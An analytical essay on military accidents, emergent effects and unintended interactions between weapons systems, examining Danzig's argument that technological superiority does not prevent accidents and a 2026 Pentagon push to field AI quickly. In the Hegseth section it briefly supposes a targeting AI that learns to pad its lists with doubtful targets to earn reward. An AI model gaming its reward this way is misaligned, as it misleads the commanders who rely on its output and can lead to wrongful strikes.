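# Accidents and unintended interactions between military systems as a security risk

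## What counts as an accident, an emergent effect or an unintended interaction

An accident is harm that a military system or its users cause and that nobody intended. Examples include a bomb that lands on the wrong town, a missile crew that shoots down an allied aircraft, and a warning system that reports an attack that is not happening. Most accidents stay local. They matter to security because a few have widened wars, and because the usual instruments of defence policy are aimed at an enemy and do not obviously help with a cracked valve or a tired radar operator.

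Because weapons are meant to cause harm, a definition of an accident must specify which harm is unintended. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as harm to people whom nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended. "Failure" is a broader term for any loss of intended function, whether or not someone gets hurt. For example, a missile that falls into an empty stretch of sea has failed without causing an accident.

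### Four sources of harm

The simplest source of accidents is component failure, in which a part stops working. For example, the fins on a bomb jam, and the bomb falls short and hits a village.

In an error of analysis or operation, the equipment may work correctly while people misread or mishandle it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph on escalation, lists the example of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin that defended themselves for hours in August 1964 against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. This category also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a crew fires because the console has labelled a track hostile.

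An emergent effect is behaviour of a whole that cannot be inferred by examining each part separately. UNIDIR gives the example of autonomous weapons that together end up closing an area to friendly as well as hostile forces. Each weapon might pass every test on its own.

An unintended interaction occurs when systems built by different organisations or states affect one another in a way neither builder designed. It differs from an emergent effect partly because the systems have different owners. A military that owns a whole system can at least try to test all of it, but nobody can test two rivals' secret equipment together.

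Stray drones in the Baltic states are a recent example. At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), officials and analysts thought the likely cause was Russian jamming and spoofing, which block satellite navigation signals or replace them with false ones. Ukraine built its drones to hit targets in Russia, and Russia set up its transmitters to protect those targets, but neither country planned for a drone to hit Estonia.

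That is the most likely account, but not the only one. Estonia had counted 39 entries into its airspace by early December, and Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives human or technical errors in setting the routes as another possible cause. In Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026), a Ukrainian spokesman accused Russia of redirecting the drones and apologised in the same statement for "unintended incidents". The same wreck might therefore be evidence of a faulty part, a planner's mistake, an unintended interaction or, if Russia steered the drone into Estonia on purpose, an attack.

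Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is just as hard to classify from the outside. On 2 March 2026, during Iranian air and missile attacks, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, and the cause was still under investigation when Republic World's *Friendly Fire* (2026) reported the loss. Military aircraft commonly carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded query to show that the aircraft is friendly. Such an incident would be a component failure if the transponder had stopped working, an operating error if a gunner had ignored a correct reply, and an unintended interaction if two national systems had mismatched codes. The distinction matters because each has a different remedy.

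Nobody intends the harm in any of the four, which distinguishes them from attacks and from sabotage, in which an enemy plants the fault. The crew at the console may be unable to tell a planted fault from an ordinary one. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, therefore groups sabotage with accidents and emergent effects in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He calls the category "loss of control", meaning a military's failure to govern what its own or others' technology does. The grouping makes sense for a planner who must cope with the consequences whatever their cause. It is less useful for prevention, because threats may deter a saboteur but don't prevent coding errors.

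### What deterrence and superiority act on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) gives the example of the brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961, so that any Soviet assault on the city would run into American troops and bring America into the fight. Deterrence can threaten punishment or make success look unlikely (deterrence "by denial"). Both work by influencing the adversary's decision, so they require someone who is considering an attack, receives the message and can still hold back. A bomber crew that has strayed over a city because it is lost is not making such a decision, so a threat cannot deter it.

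Technological superiority means having more capable military technology than any adversary, and it affects the outcome of a fight. The standard example is the Gulf War of 1991. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, credits precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and networked command with driving the coalition's 100-hour ground victory over Iraq. Technology was not the only factor even there, and CNAS (2020) observed that it is rarely decisive without the right organisation, training and concepts for fighting. Superiority can also deter war, and a strategy essay from CNAS (2022) called restoring America's technological lead the best way to deter a great-power war. In both cases superiority affects an opponent, who loses the battle or decides not to start it, but the superior system may still malfunction, for example because a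 missile has a bad sensor.

Both may indirectly help with accidents, because a leader who fears retaliation has a reason to check a doubtful warning twice. But this is a by-product, and it helps only after a false warning has occurred.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Complexity is one of two properties of a system that govern how far a small fault travels. A system is complex here when its parts connect in so many ways that operators cannot easily trace a failure to its origin. UNIDIR points to "common mode" connections, in which several functions depend on the same component. If one generator feeds a ship's radar and its radio, the crew loses both at once and may suspect jamming before it suspects the generator. *Is Detrimental Unexpected IT Emergence Inevitable?*, published by ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, measures complexity by the length of the shortest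 description of the system, with a longer description making surprises more likely. This is a rough guide at best, because the surprises come from the connections between parts. A catalogue of unrelated spare parts also has a long description, but nothing emerges from it.

Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when the link between them is so quick or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A ship's gun that fires automatically on its own radar's track is tightly coupled to that radar. Requiring an officer to confirm the target by telephone loosens the coupling by allowing time to intervene.

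Complexity and tight coupling cause different problems. A land mine is tightly coupled and simple, so it can kill the wrong person, but the cause is easy to understand. A procurement ministry is complex and loosely coupled, and its mistakes usually take years to unfold. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the complexity hides the fault and the tight coupling removes the time to find it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the accidents that such systems will sooner or later produce "normal accidents". In his best-known case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their understanding of how the plant could behave.

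Systems can also become coupled when nobody meant to connect them. In financial "flash crashes", trading algorithms belonging to different firms have reacted to one another, and the speed of their reactions made the damage worse. The military counterpart is a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

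An accident matters for war and peace when it escalates a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, so one side can cross one without knowing it is there.

Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

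Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to be escalatory. In late 1950 United Nations forces advanced through North Korea on purpose. Officials had considered the possibility that China would intervene and had dismissed it. Beijing had tried to signal its intention, too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the point. China entered the war, which went on for two more years. (Historians long took the approach to the Yalu River as the trigger; later work in Chinese records suggests it was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south. Even in hindsight the threshold was hard to find.)

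*Dangerous Thresholds* concludes that strategists can deter deliberate escalation but have to manage the inadvertent and accidental kinds. An adversary that escalates inadvertently has not noticed that there is a choice to make, so it needs information before it needs a threat. The causes of accidental escalation are usually at the front line, where the remedies are reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and better-trained operators. The monograph also notes that conflicts can escalate by accident but almost never de-escalate that way, which makes these risks more worrying.

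Some events do not fit neatly into one category. The United States deliberately bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response to a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that had not happened. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, examined three ways in which Russia and the West might escalate unintentionally. Hitting a NATO asset by mistake would be accidental. Striking a command system that the attacker regards as conventional, but that also serves the other side's nuclear forces, would be inadvertent. A Russian attack based on false intelligence would resemble the Tonkin case, because the decision to attack would be deliberate but based on an error. *Dangerous Thresholds* extends the accidental category to acts that soldiers intend but their leaders do not, and so includes the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003. This is far from the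 ordinary meaning of "accidental", since the guards intended the abuse and only the strategic damage was unintended.

### Harm without a fault or a villain

Some harms involve neither misuse nor malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that sorting a technology's dangers into misuse and accident considers only the last step in the causal chain. Their example was from 1914, when interlocking railway schedules forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On a prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that many of those governments entered for defensive reasons, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

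They called the danger structural risk, in which the incentives and dynamics of a situation produce harm without any part failing or any one person being to blame. To test for it, they imagine one person behaving differently. If the level of risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. In a nuclear example, AI and better sensors let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state fears losing its ability to retaliate, so in a crisis it feels pressure to escalate first, even if its motives are defensive and every machine is working.

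Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks from AI into three categories. In the first, existing pressures distort how people use a technology, as when a race between states hurries an untested system into service. In the second, the technology comes first and changes the pressures, for instance by making attack easier than defence. The third is a feedback loop, in which distrust speeds up deployment, which then deepens the distrust. Kilian concedes that deciding which came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and he cites researchers who think most AI risks are structural. If they are right, structural risk is not a separate kind of event. The term is more useful as a reminder to ask what made the fault likely, or the error tempting, in any accident.

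Rivalry often contributes to accidents, which limits the claim that they lie "outside strategic competition". UNIDIR describes nuclear warning and launch systems as a compromise between keeping the weapons safe and keeping them ready to fire at short notice. A commander who wants surprise may order radio silence, which cuts the link an operator could use to stop a weapon that behaves unexpectedly. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that measures to deter an enemy can raise the chance of an accident, and in brinkmanship a government deliberately lets the shared risk of disaster grow to frighten the other side. The claim is still right in that the harm from an accident does not depend on a rival's intent. If the drone that hit the chimney at Auvere was a stray, it would have done the same damage whatever Moscow's intentions toward Estonia were.

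There is disagreement about how serious the danger is and what controls it. Danzig argues that technological superiority does not protect against accidents, while others think that falling behind a rival is the greater danger. A more hopeful view is that design, discipline and human supervision can control accidents. Its supporters point to high-reliability organisations, which use training, redundancy and learning from error to run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Sceptics reply that accidents do not start wars, and truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to an essay from CNAS (2024). Much of the disagreement is about what happens when separately built systems interact, and whether automated systems would escalate a crisis by themselves. It is also about whether rivals can reduce the risk together, for example through confidence-building measures, which make their conduct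 more predictable without limiting their forces by treaty.

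## The view that superiority does not protect against accidents

Danzig wrote the CNAS report *Technology Roulette* for American officials who assume that the United States should have better military technology than any other country. He accepts their reasons for wanting superiority but objects that they equate it with security. He argues that pursuing superiority brings accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and that a lead over rivals does little to prevent them.

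He had already drafted the manuscript when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced technology, gave the think tank $260,000 so that he could revise and publish it. A second grant, of $400,352, paid for him to present the argument to more American officials and to national security leaders abroad.

### The argument step by step

Danzig begins by describing new military technology as complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Operators cannot see why an opaque system did what it did. Nobody has used a novel system long enough to learn where it goes wrong, and an interactive system behaves differently depending on what the systems around it are doing. Danzig infers that the American national security establishment will, on a number of occasions, lose control of what it creates. The announcement of an Oxford talk on the CNAS report called this inevitable, which is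 a weaker claim than it sounds, because something will always go wrong with enough machines and enough years. How often and how badly things go wrong is what matters.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) that she doubted the US Defense Department would remove unnecessary complexity from even its most crucial nuclear systems. She also wrote that losses come as much from an inability to manage such systems as from flaws in the technology. If she is right, a simpler system run by the same organisation might still fail badly.

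Deterrence does not help here, in Danzig's view, because it discourages people who mean harm, and an accident needs no such person.

New technology also spreads. Danzig claims that proliferation almost always follows closely on innovation, so several militaries soon share a technology in which the United States once led. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an account of the report with an interview, gives the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as examples. But "closely" is doubtful, because technologies spread at very different speeds. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, while China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than thirty years after America's first stealth aircraft. Governments can also slow the spread. Danzig himself points out that there are nine nuclear powers today, although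 many experts in the 1960s expected dozens, and he gives arms control some of the credit.

The militaries that adopt a technology later may be less careful with it. Danzig expects their safety standards to be less ambitious than American ones and their safety budgets to be smaller. He may be right, but this is the least secure step in the argument. A latecomer can copy the safety devices along with the weapon, and can learn from accidents that the pioneer had to suffer first. Most of the military accidents that Breaking Defense lists are American, too. (The United States publishes more about its accidents than Russia or China does, so the list is no guide to who is more careful.)

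Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, but he does not claim that the United States would be safer overall with worse weapons.

### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers

Danzig takes his evidence from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, which have all been around long enough to have a record.

The nuclear record includes very different kinds of mistake. In 1954 American scientists set off a bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo, that was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Fallout contaminated more than 600 people, by Breaking Defense's count. The cause was not equipment failure or operator error, but that the designers did not fully understand what they had built. In 1961 a B-52 bomber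 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, neither of which detonated. This accident is harder to interpret, because it shows that a military can lose control of its most dangerous weapons, but also that the safety devices worked at least well enough to prevent a detonation.

Breaking Defense, drawing on Danzig and other sources, gives the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example from aviation. A minor sensor fault caused the autopilot to switch off, unexpectedly returning the aircraft to full manual control. The junior pilot apparently panicked and pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The computerised protections that would normally have prevented the stall had also stopped working. The crash is therefore hard to blame on automation as such, since the trouble began when the automation stopped.

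Airliners are also something of a counterexample, because they have become far more complex since the 1960s and far safer. But engineers could learn from millions of flights and almost never faced an enemy trying to make the aircraft crash. Danzig told Breaking Defense that military testing cannot really replicate what an enemy will do, so armed forces will meet some tactics and technologies for the first time in battle. Armed forces can therefore only partly rely on the kind of learning that made airliners safe.

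Danzig had already written about digital systems in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* in 2014. According to *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that the features that make these systems useful also make them insecure. Networks that help people collaborate give intruders more ways in, and an organisation that gathers its data in one place works more efficiently but can lose far more in a single attack. Danzig concludes that militaries should act at the design stage, because once they depend on a technology, regaining control of it is extremely expensive and may be impossible.

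Most of that evidence is about intruders, though, whom a government can at least try to deter. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, deals more directly with accidents. During the Cold War, accidents with computerised early-warning systems caused numerous nuclear near misses. The article also discusses the navigation software on the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017. Navies still rely on this kind of software, and *Machine Failing* ranks an accident at sea among the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

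### Danzig's reading of 1914

Danzig uses the outbreak of the First World War to show how several failures might compound one another. The powers of 1914 had never used railways, telegraphs, mass mobilisation, quick-firing artillery and machine guns together on such a scale. Each government could put a huge army in the field quickly, so each had a reason to move before its neighbour. The German plan was so intricate that nobody could rewrite it at short notice. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals said no, because the change would throw the army into chaos.

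Historians have challenged the older view that miscalculation and rigid timetables led to an inadvertent war in 1914, as Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a study that compares the railways of that period with cyber weapons. The generals' answer to the Kaiser is also open to dispute. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the German army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the army could have turned east.

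Whichever side is right about the war, 1914 is an example of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, not of an accident. It is better evidence for a narrower claim, which Danzig also makes, that a person can have the final say and still have very little to decide. The Kaiser was fully "in the loop", but he believed he could only approve the plan his staff had prepared or wreck his own army.

### A model of deterrence and accidents

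A small model makes the logic easier to check. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, and Danzig does not use it.

An attacker strikes if the gain it expects, *G*, is greater than the loss it expects, *L*. Deterrence adds a threatened punishment, *T*, so that the attacker strikes only if *G* is greater than *L* + *T*. For example, if the gain is 10 and the loss is 6, the attacker strikes. Threatening a punishment of 5 raises the total expected loss to 11, so the attacker holds back.

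Accidents follow a different formula. The expected loss from them in a year is

*L* = *N* × *e* × *D*

where *N* is the number of exposures, meaning occasions on which an accident could happen, such as flights with live weapons. The error rate, *e*, is the chance that one exposure ends in an accident, and *D* is the average damage when it does. With 1,000 exposures, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and damage of 500 million dollars, the expected loss is 50 million dollars a year. *T* appears nowhere in the formula. A government can double its threat and the expected loss is still 50 million.

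Now suppose the government fields a new generation of weapons to stay ahead. Exposures double to 2,000, and the error rate also doubles because crews do not yet understand the equipment. The expected loss rises to 200 million. This example illustrates Danzig's conclusion, which follows only if *N* and *e* actually rise.

Danzig expects more exposures because systems interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. A group of *n* systems contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from ten systems to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

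Who owns the systems also matters. If the first ten are American and a rival then builds copies of all ten, each country has 45 pairs among its own systems, and another 100 pairs join an American system to a foreign one. So when a technology spreads, most of the new pairs are ones that neither side can test in advance.

These pairs are opportunities for an accident, and most will never produce one. A submarine's sonar and an army's payroll system may never affect each other, while two air-defence radars on opposite sides of a border may do so every night. The formula also leaves out effects that involve three systems at once, and twenty systems make 1,140 groups of three. To estimate the number of accidents, an analyst would need evidence from actual cases of how often each pair interacts and how often an interaction goes wrong.

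### Could superiority make accidents rarer?

Military superiority could protect against accidents if it prevents wars, because armed forces have many more chances for accidents in a war than in peacetime. The Kuwaiti gunners who shot down three American F-15s, for example, were under Iranian attack and would not otherwise have been firing. If superior weapons had deterred that attack, they would have prevented the friendly fire as well.

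But deterrence also creates exposures. The B-52 that broke up over North Carolina was on airborne alert, the US Air Force's practice of keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The flight was meant to make a threat credible. So although *T* does not appear in the accident formula, the forces that make *T* credible add to *N*. Superiority could raise or lower the number of exposures, depending on how many wars it prevents and how much patrolling and alert flying it takes to prevent them.

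The comparison also depends on the cost of the wars themselves. In the example above, the new weapons added 150 million dollars a year in accidental losses. If a war would cost a trillion dollars, the weapons would offset those losses by lowering the annual chance of war by 0.015 percentage points. Anyone who thinks that superiority deters wars at all will think it lowers the chance by at least that much. If the typical accident is instead a thousand times worse, more like an escaped pathogen than a crashed aircraft, then at the same error rate the weapons would have to lower the annual chance of war by 15 percentage points, which is more than the total risk in most years. Real error rates for anything so dangerous are presumably far lower. Because the result depends so heavily on *e* and *D*, Danzig's argument shows that accidental losses should be counted but cannot show that they outweigh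 the benefit of deterrence.

Better technology may also lower the error rate. Danzig himself gave an example in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview. He described an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers used "formal methods", mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires, to protect helicopters against cyberattack by a friendly "red team".

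If the number of pairs rises from 45 to 190 and nothing else changes, the error rate per pair must fall by about 76 per cent to keep the expected loss the same. That is a large reduction, but airlines have cut their rate of fatal accidents by more than that since the 1960s, by flying similar aircraft for decades and correcting faults as they found them. A military that insists on being ahead keeps replacing equipment its crews know how to use with equipment they have yet to learn, so it may lose some of the benefit of a better design. A proof also covers only what the specification covers, which will not include interactions with a rival's secret system.

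### Why Danzig thinks nobody can measure the risk

Danzig says that the United States cannot reliably estimate these risks, and that there is no apparent way to eliminate them or even keep them from growing. The first claim is easy to defend for a new system. Suppose a weapon goes through 300 trials without an accident. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, because a weapon with that rate would complete 300 trials without an accident about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble combat, which Danzig doubts.

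The people who make the estimates are also prone to optimism. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several causes, including the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their own projects will take and what they will cost), the American military's "can-do" ethos, and programme managers who misrepresent their programmes' prospects to get money. These habits distort estimates of how well a weapon will perform, and estimates of how often it will misfire are probably no more reliable.

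One can know that a risk will rise without being able to estimate its size, but Danzig's claim that this risk will rise assumes that error rates will not fall faster than exposures grow. He gives reasons to expect this in the early years of a technology, but they are weaker for a mature one.

### A human in the loop

Danzig argues that keeping a person "in the loop" to make the final decision to use force, which is the usual reassurance, has a small and declining benefit. A modern commander sees the battle through radar, sonar and satellites, and computers merge the data before anyone looks at it. Breaking Defense notes that a person who depends on a machine for information cannot independently check it.

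A human check catches far more of a computer's errors when the human has separate information. If the computer misses 1 error in 100, and the human independently misses 1 in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000. If the human sees only the computer's output, and that output looks convincing when it is wrong, together they still miss close to 1 in 100.

Danzig returned to the point in the ChinaTalk interview with the example of a president who has perhaps 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. The president must rely on satellite detections interpreted by models, is unlikely to understand how either works, and has no report from anyone who saw a missile launch. Danzig allowed that a president could still ask whether it was reasonable to expect an attack in the circumstances. This is a bigger concession than he makes it sound, because that judgement does not come from the sensors, and the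 arithmetic requires a check that uses separate information. People dispute how often real crews manage such a check, and supporters of human supervision think that training and good design can do much more than Danzig allows.

### What Danzig would do

Danzig does not expect every accident to be prevented, so he wants the American military to assume that some will happen. The military puts immense energy into preparing for malevolent enemies. He would shift some of that energy to planning for accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, so that officials have thought about what to do before one happens. This planning lowers *D* in the model.

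He also wants designers to care about how a system fails and recovers, not just how well it works. One of his examples is a built-in off switch. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was programmed to shut down after a certain date, and DARPA's Safe Genes programme is looking for similar switches for altered DNA. However, Stuxnet spread to computers in many other countries before that date, so a shutdown date limits how long an escape lasts but does not prevent one.

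Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used before starting a new programme when he was director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its questions include how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme, and whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it. The last question applies Danzig's premise about proliferation to a single programme while it can still be rejected. The list does not cover whether a rival would develop the technology anyway. If a rival would, American restraint would prevent fewer accidents than the last question implies.

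Danzig's most demanding recommendation is that the United States should help its opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. A virus or an AI system that someone else releases by mistake could harm the United States too.

### Danzig's view in 2025

In 2025 RAND published Danzig's paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*. He also discussed the importance of speed in developing and using AI in a Defense & Aerospace Report interview, *Richard Danzig on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity & National Security* (2025). Readers of *Technology Roulette* might not have expected this emphasis on speed. Danzig told ChinaTalk that AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, and that whoever gains this capability first has an advantage that is "significant but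 perishable". A country that moves first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and can deter an opponent from attacking by planting ways into the opponent's software.

He still worried about accidents. In the same interview he imagined an attack taking place after the United States and its opponents had both developed AI systems for cyberattack. The victim might not know whether the attack was deliberate, the result of a machine malfunctioning, or the equivalent of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory.

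This affects the model. If the victim of an accident may mistake it for an attack and carry out the threatened punishment, the expected loss becomes

*L* = *N* × *e* × (*D* + *f* × *T*)

where *f* is the chance of that mistake, and *T* now stands for the damage that the punishment would do. Take the original figures, a 1 per cent chance of misreading and a punishment that would do 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected loss triples, from 50 million to 150 million dollars a year. The threat does enter the formula after all, and it makes accidents more costly. On the other hand, fear of retaliation may make leaders check more carefully, which lowers *f*. People who believe that accidents do not start wars are in effect saying that *f* is close to zero.

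This makes Danzig's advice about planting code in an opponent's software look riskier. The code links the systems of two rival militaries, and only one military knows about the link. If the code malfunctions, the other side will find hostile software in a damaged network and will have little reason to believe the damage was accidental.

Danzig's two positions are consistent, since one can believe that a lead does not prevent accidents and still want it for other reasons, as he did in 2018. His emphasis has changed considerably, though, and haste tends to reduce the testing and careful design he recommended then. Another RAND author, Jackson (2026), tries to reconcile safety with competition in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

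Danzig still thinks that followers catch up fast and that people exaggerate the gaps between countries such as the United States and China. But he now adds that even a short gap can be critical if the country with the advantage knows how to use it. He also thinks an early lead might grow instead of shrinking if AI systems become able to improve themselves, though he finds this possibility hard to weigh.

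## The view that falling behind is the greater danger

Danzig wants the United States to move quickly while preparing for accidents, but Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has told his department that speed matters more. (The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since 2025.) On 9 January 2026, he set out this policy in the department's artificial intelligence strategy, a memorandum to senior commanders and officials (Department of War, 2026). He defended it three days later in a speech at SpaceX's rocket factory in Texas.

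### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth's central claim in the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means the match between what a system does and what the people responsible for it want. A targeting program is badly aligned if developers reward it for finding targets and it learns to pad its lists with doubtful ones. So Hegseth accepts that some of the department's AI will not quite do what it should, and he tells commanders that waiting for a better version is the greater risk.

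He reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that in a race "speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One would use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

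Hegseth lists test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, among the areas where he wants officials to eliminate "blockers". He may mean that officials should remove whatever slows testing, or that testing is itself a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. He used a similar phrase in a speech at SpaceX, according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. There he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", meaning that a slow approval can endanger troops just as a faulty weapon can. Under either reading, a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

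In the speech Hegseth also attacked the older way of developing weapons, which moves an invention from laboratory to prototype to test in a fixed order that can take decades. He thought it arrogant to assume that planners could see so far ahead, and he complained that the department had never accepted failure and so never learned. He wants constant experiments instead, including quarterly mock battles in which units try out swarms of AI-coordinated machines and find out what goes wrong. This is an argument for safety as well as speed, since a mock battle may expose faults that nobody in a laboratory would have looked for.

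The measurements that Hegseth ordered are more worrying than the slogans. In the memorandum, he asked for figures on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and wrote that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. The unclassified text contains no request for a count of errors or accidents. A project leader whose budget depends on usage has a reason to release a doubtful system quickly and keep quiet about its mistakes.

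### Arguments for fielding early

Hegseth mostly asserts his ranking of the risks, but there are good arguments for it. The simplest is that losing a war usually does far more harm than an accident. A defeated country may lose territory, allies or its independence, while most military accidents kill a few people and destroy some expensive equipment. Kuwaiti gunners shot down three American F-15s in March, for example, but the US Air Force could carry on with the war.

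Another argument is that people learn things from using a system in the field that they would not learn from testing it. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000 uses, an army needs about 30,000 uses in a row without an error. A test range that runs 20 trials a day would take about four years to reach that number, while 100 units that each used the system 20 times a day would take 15 days. The units would also use it in bad weather, with tired crews and against a real enemy, which answers part of Danzig's complaint that tests do not resemble combat.

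But people in the field suffer the consequences of the errors. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, those 15 days produce about 30 errors. That may be acceptable when the system orders spare parts, but not when it chooses targets. SpaceX can learn from an explosion because its prototypes carry no crew. Hegseth demands the same haste for GenAI.mil as for agents that help to decide whom to attack. GenAI.mil gives AI models to about three million military and civilian staff, and his own argument supports much more haste there than for the agents.

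A third argument is that better sensing and checking can prevent accidents, so delay causes some accidents too. A military that waits for a new system continues to use the old one, which also makes mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare a target list with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. If the old method picks a wrong target once in 1,000 times and the new one once in 2,000, every month of delay causes avoidable deaths, and speed does not conflict with safety. But someone has to test the new method to establish that it is better.

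### The trade-off as an inequality

Where speed and safety do conflict, four estimates determine which should win. Suppose a new system could enter service now or after a year of testing. A government that wants the lower expected cost should field it now if

*d* × *W* > *a* × *H*

where *d* is the chance of defeat that the delay adds and *W* is the cost of defeat. On the other side, *a* is the chance of a serious accident that haste adds, and *H* is the cost of that accident. Hegseth's claim amounts to saying that the left side is larger. He gives no figures for any of the four.

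In an example with invented numbers, a year's delay adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a war, and defeat would cost 2 trillion dollars, so the expected cost of delay is 2 billion dollars. Haste adds a 1 in 5 chance of a serious accident that would cost 1 billion dollars, so its expected cost is 200 million dollars. Fielding early is the better choice here because the expected cost of delay is ten times that of haste. The table shows how far each estimate would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse this result.

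| Estimate | Value in the example | Value that reverses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of defeat from delay (*d*) | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of defeat (*W*) | $2 trillion | Below $200 billion |
| Added chance of an accident from haste (*a*) | 1 in 5 | None: even a certain accident costs too little |
| Cost of the accident (*H*) | $1 billion | Above $10 billion |

So people who favour speed can admit that haste causes accidents, even many, provided they stay small. Their case is weakest on the cost of an accident. Suppose that an accident has some chance of starting a war as costly as the defeat in the example. Its expected cost is then 1 billion dollars plus that chance times 2 trillion, which passes 10 billion once the chance exceeds 0.45 per cent, or about 1 in 220. Someone who thinks that one accident in a hundred would start such a war should want the year of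 testing.

The added chance of defeat is the other weak point. One way to arrive at 1 in 1,000 is to assume a 2 per cent chance of a major war during the year and a 5 per cent chance that its outcome would depend on this system. The second figure seems high for most systems. If only one war in 200 would depend on the system, the added chance of defeat falls to 1 in 10,000 and the advantage of speed disappears. For a tool that writes office memos, the chance is presumably far lower still. The case for speed is stronger for AI as a whole, because a country that delayed all its systems for a year might well put itself at a real disadvantage, but rushing them all would also cause many more accidents.

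The inequality also leaves out the most important practical choice, which is how much to test. On the same figures, a week's delay costs about 38 million dollars. If the first week of testing removes a fifth of the added accident risk, it saves 40 million and is worth doing, even though a full year is not. Early tests often find the crudest faults, so some testing will usually be worthwhile even for a government that is right to hurry. An official can't use the rule that slowness is worse than imperfection to decide when to stop testing.

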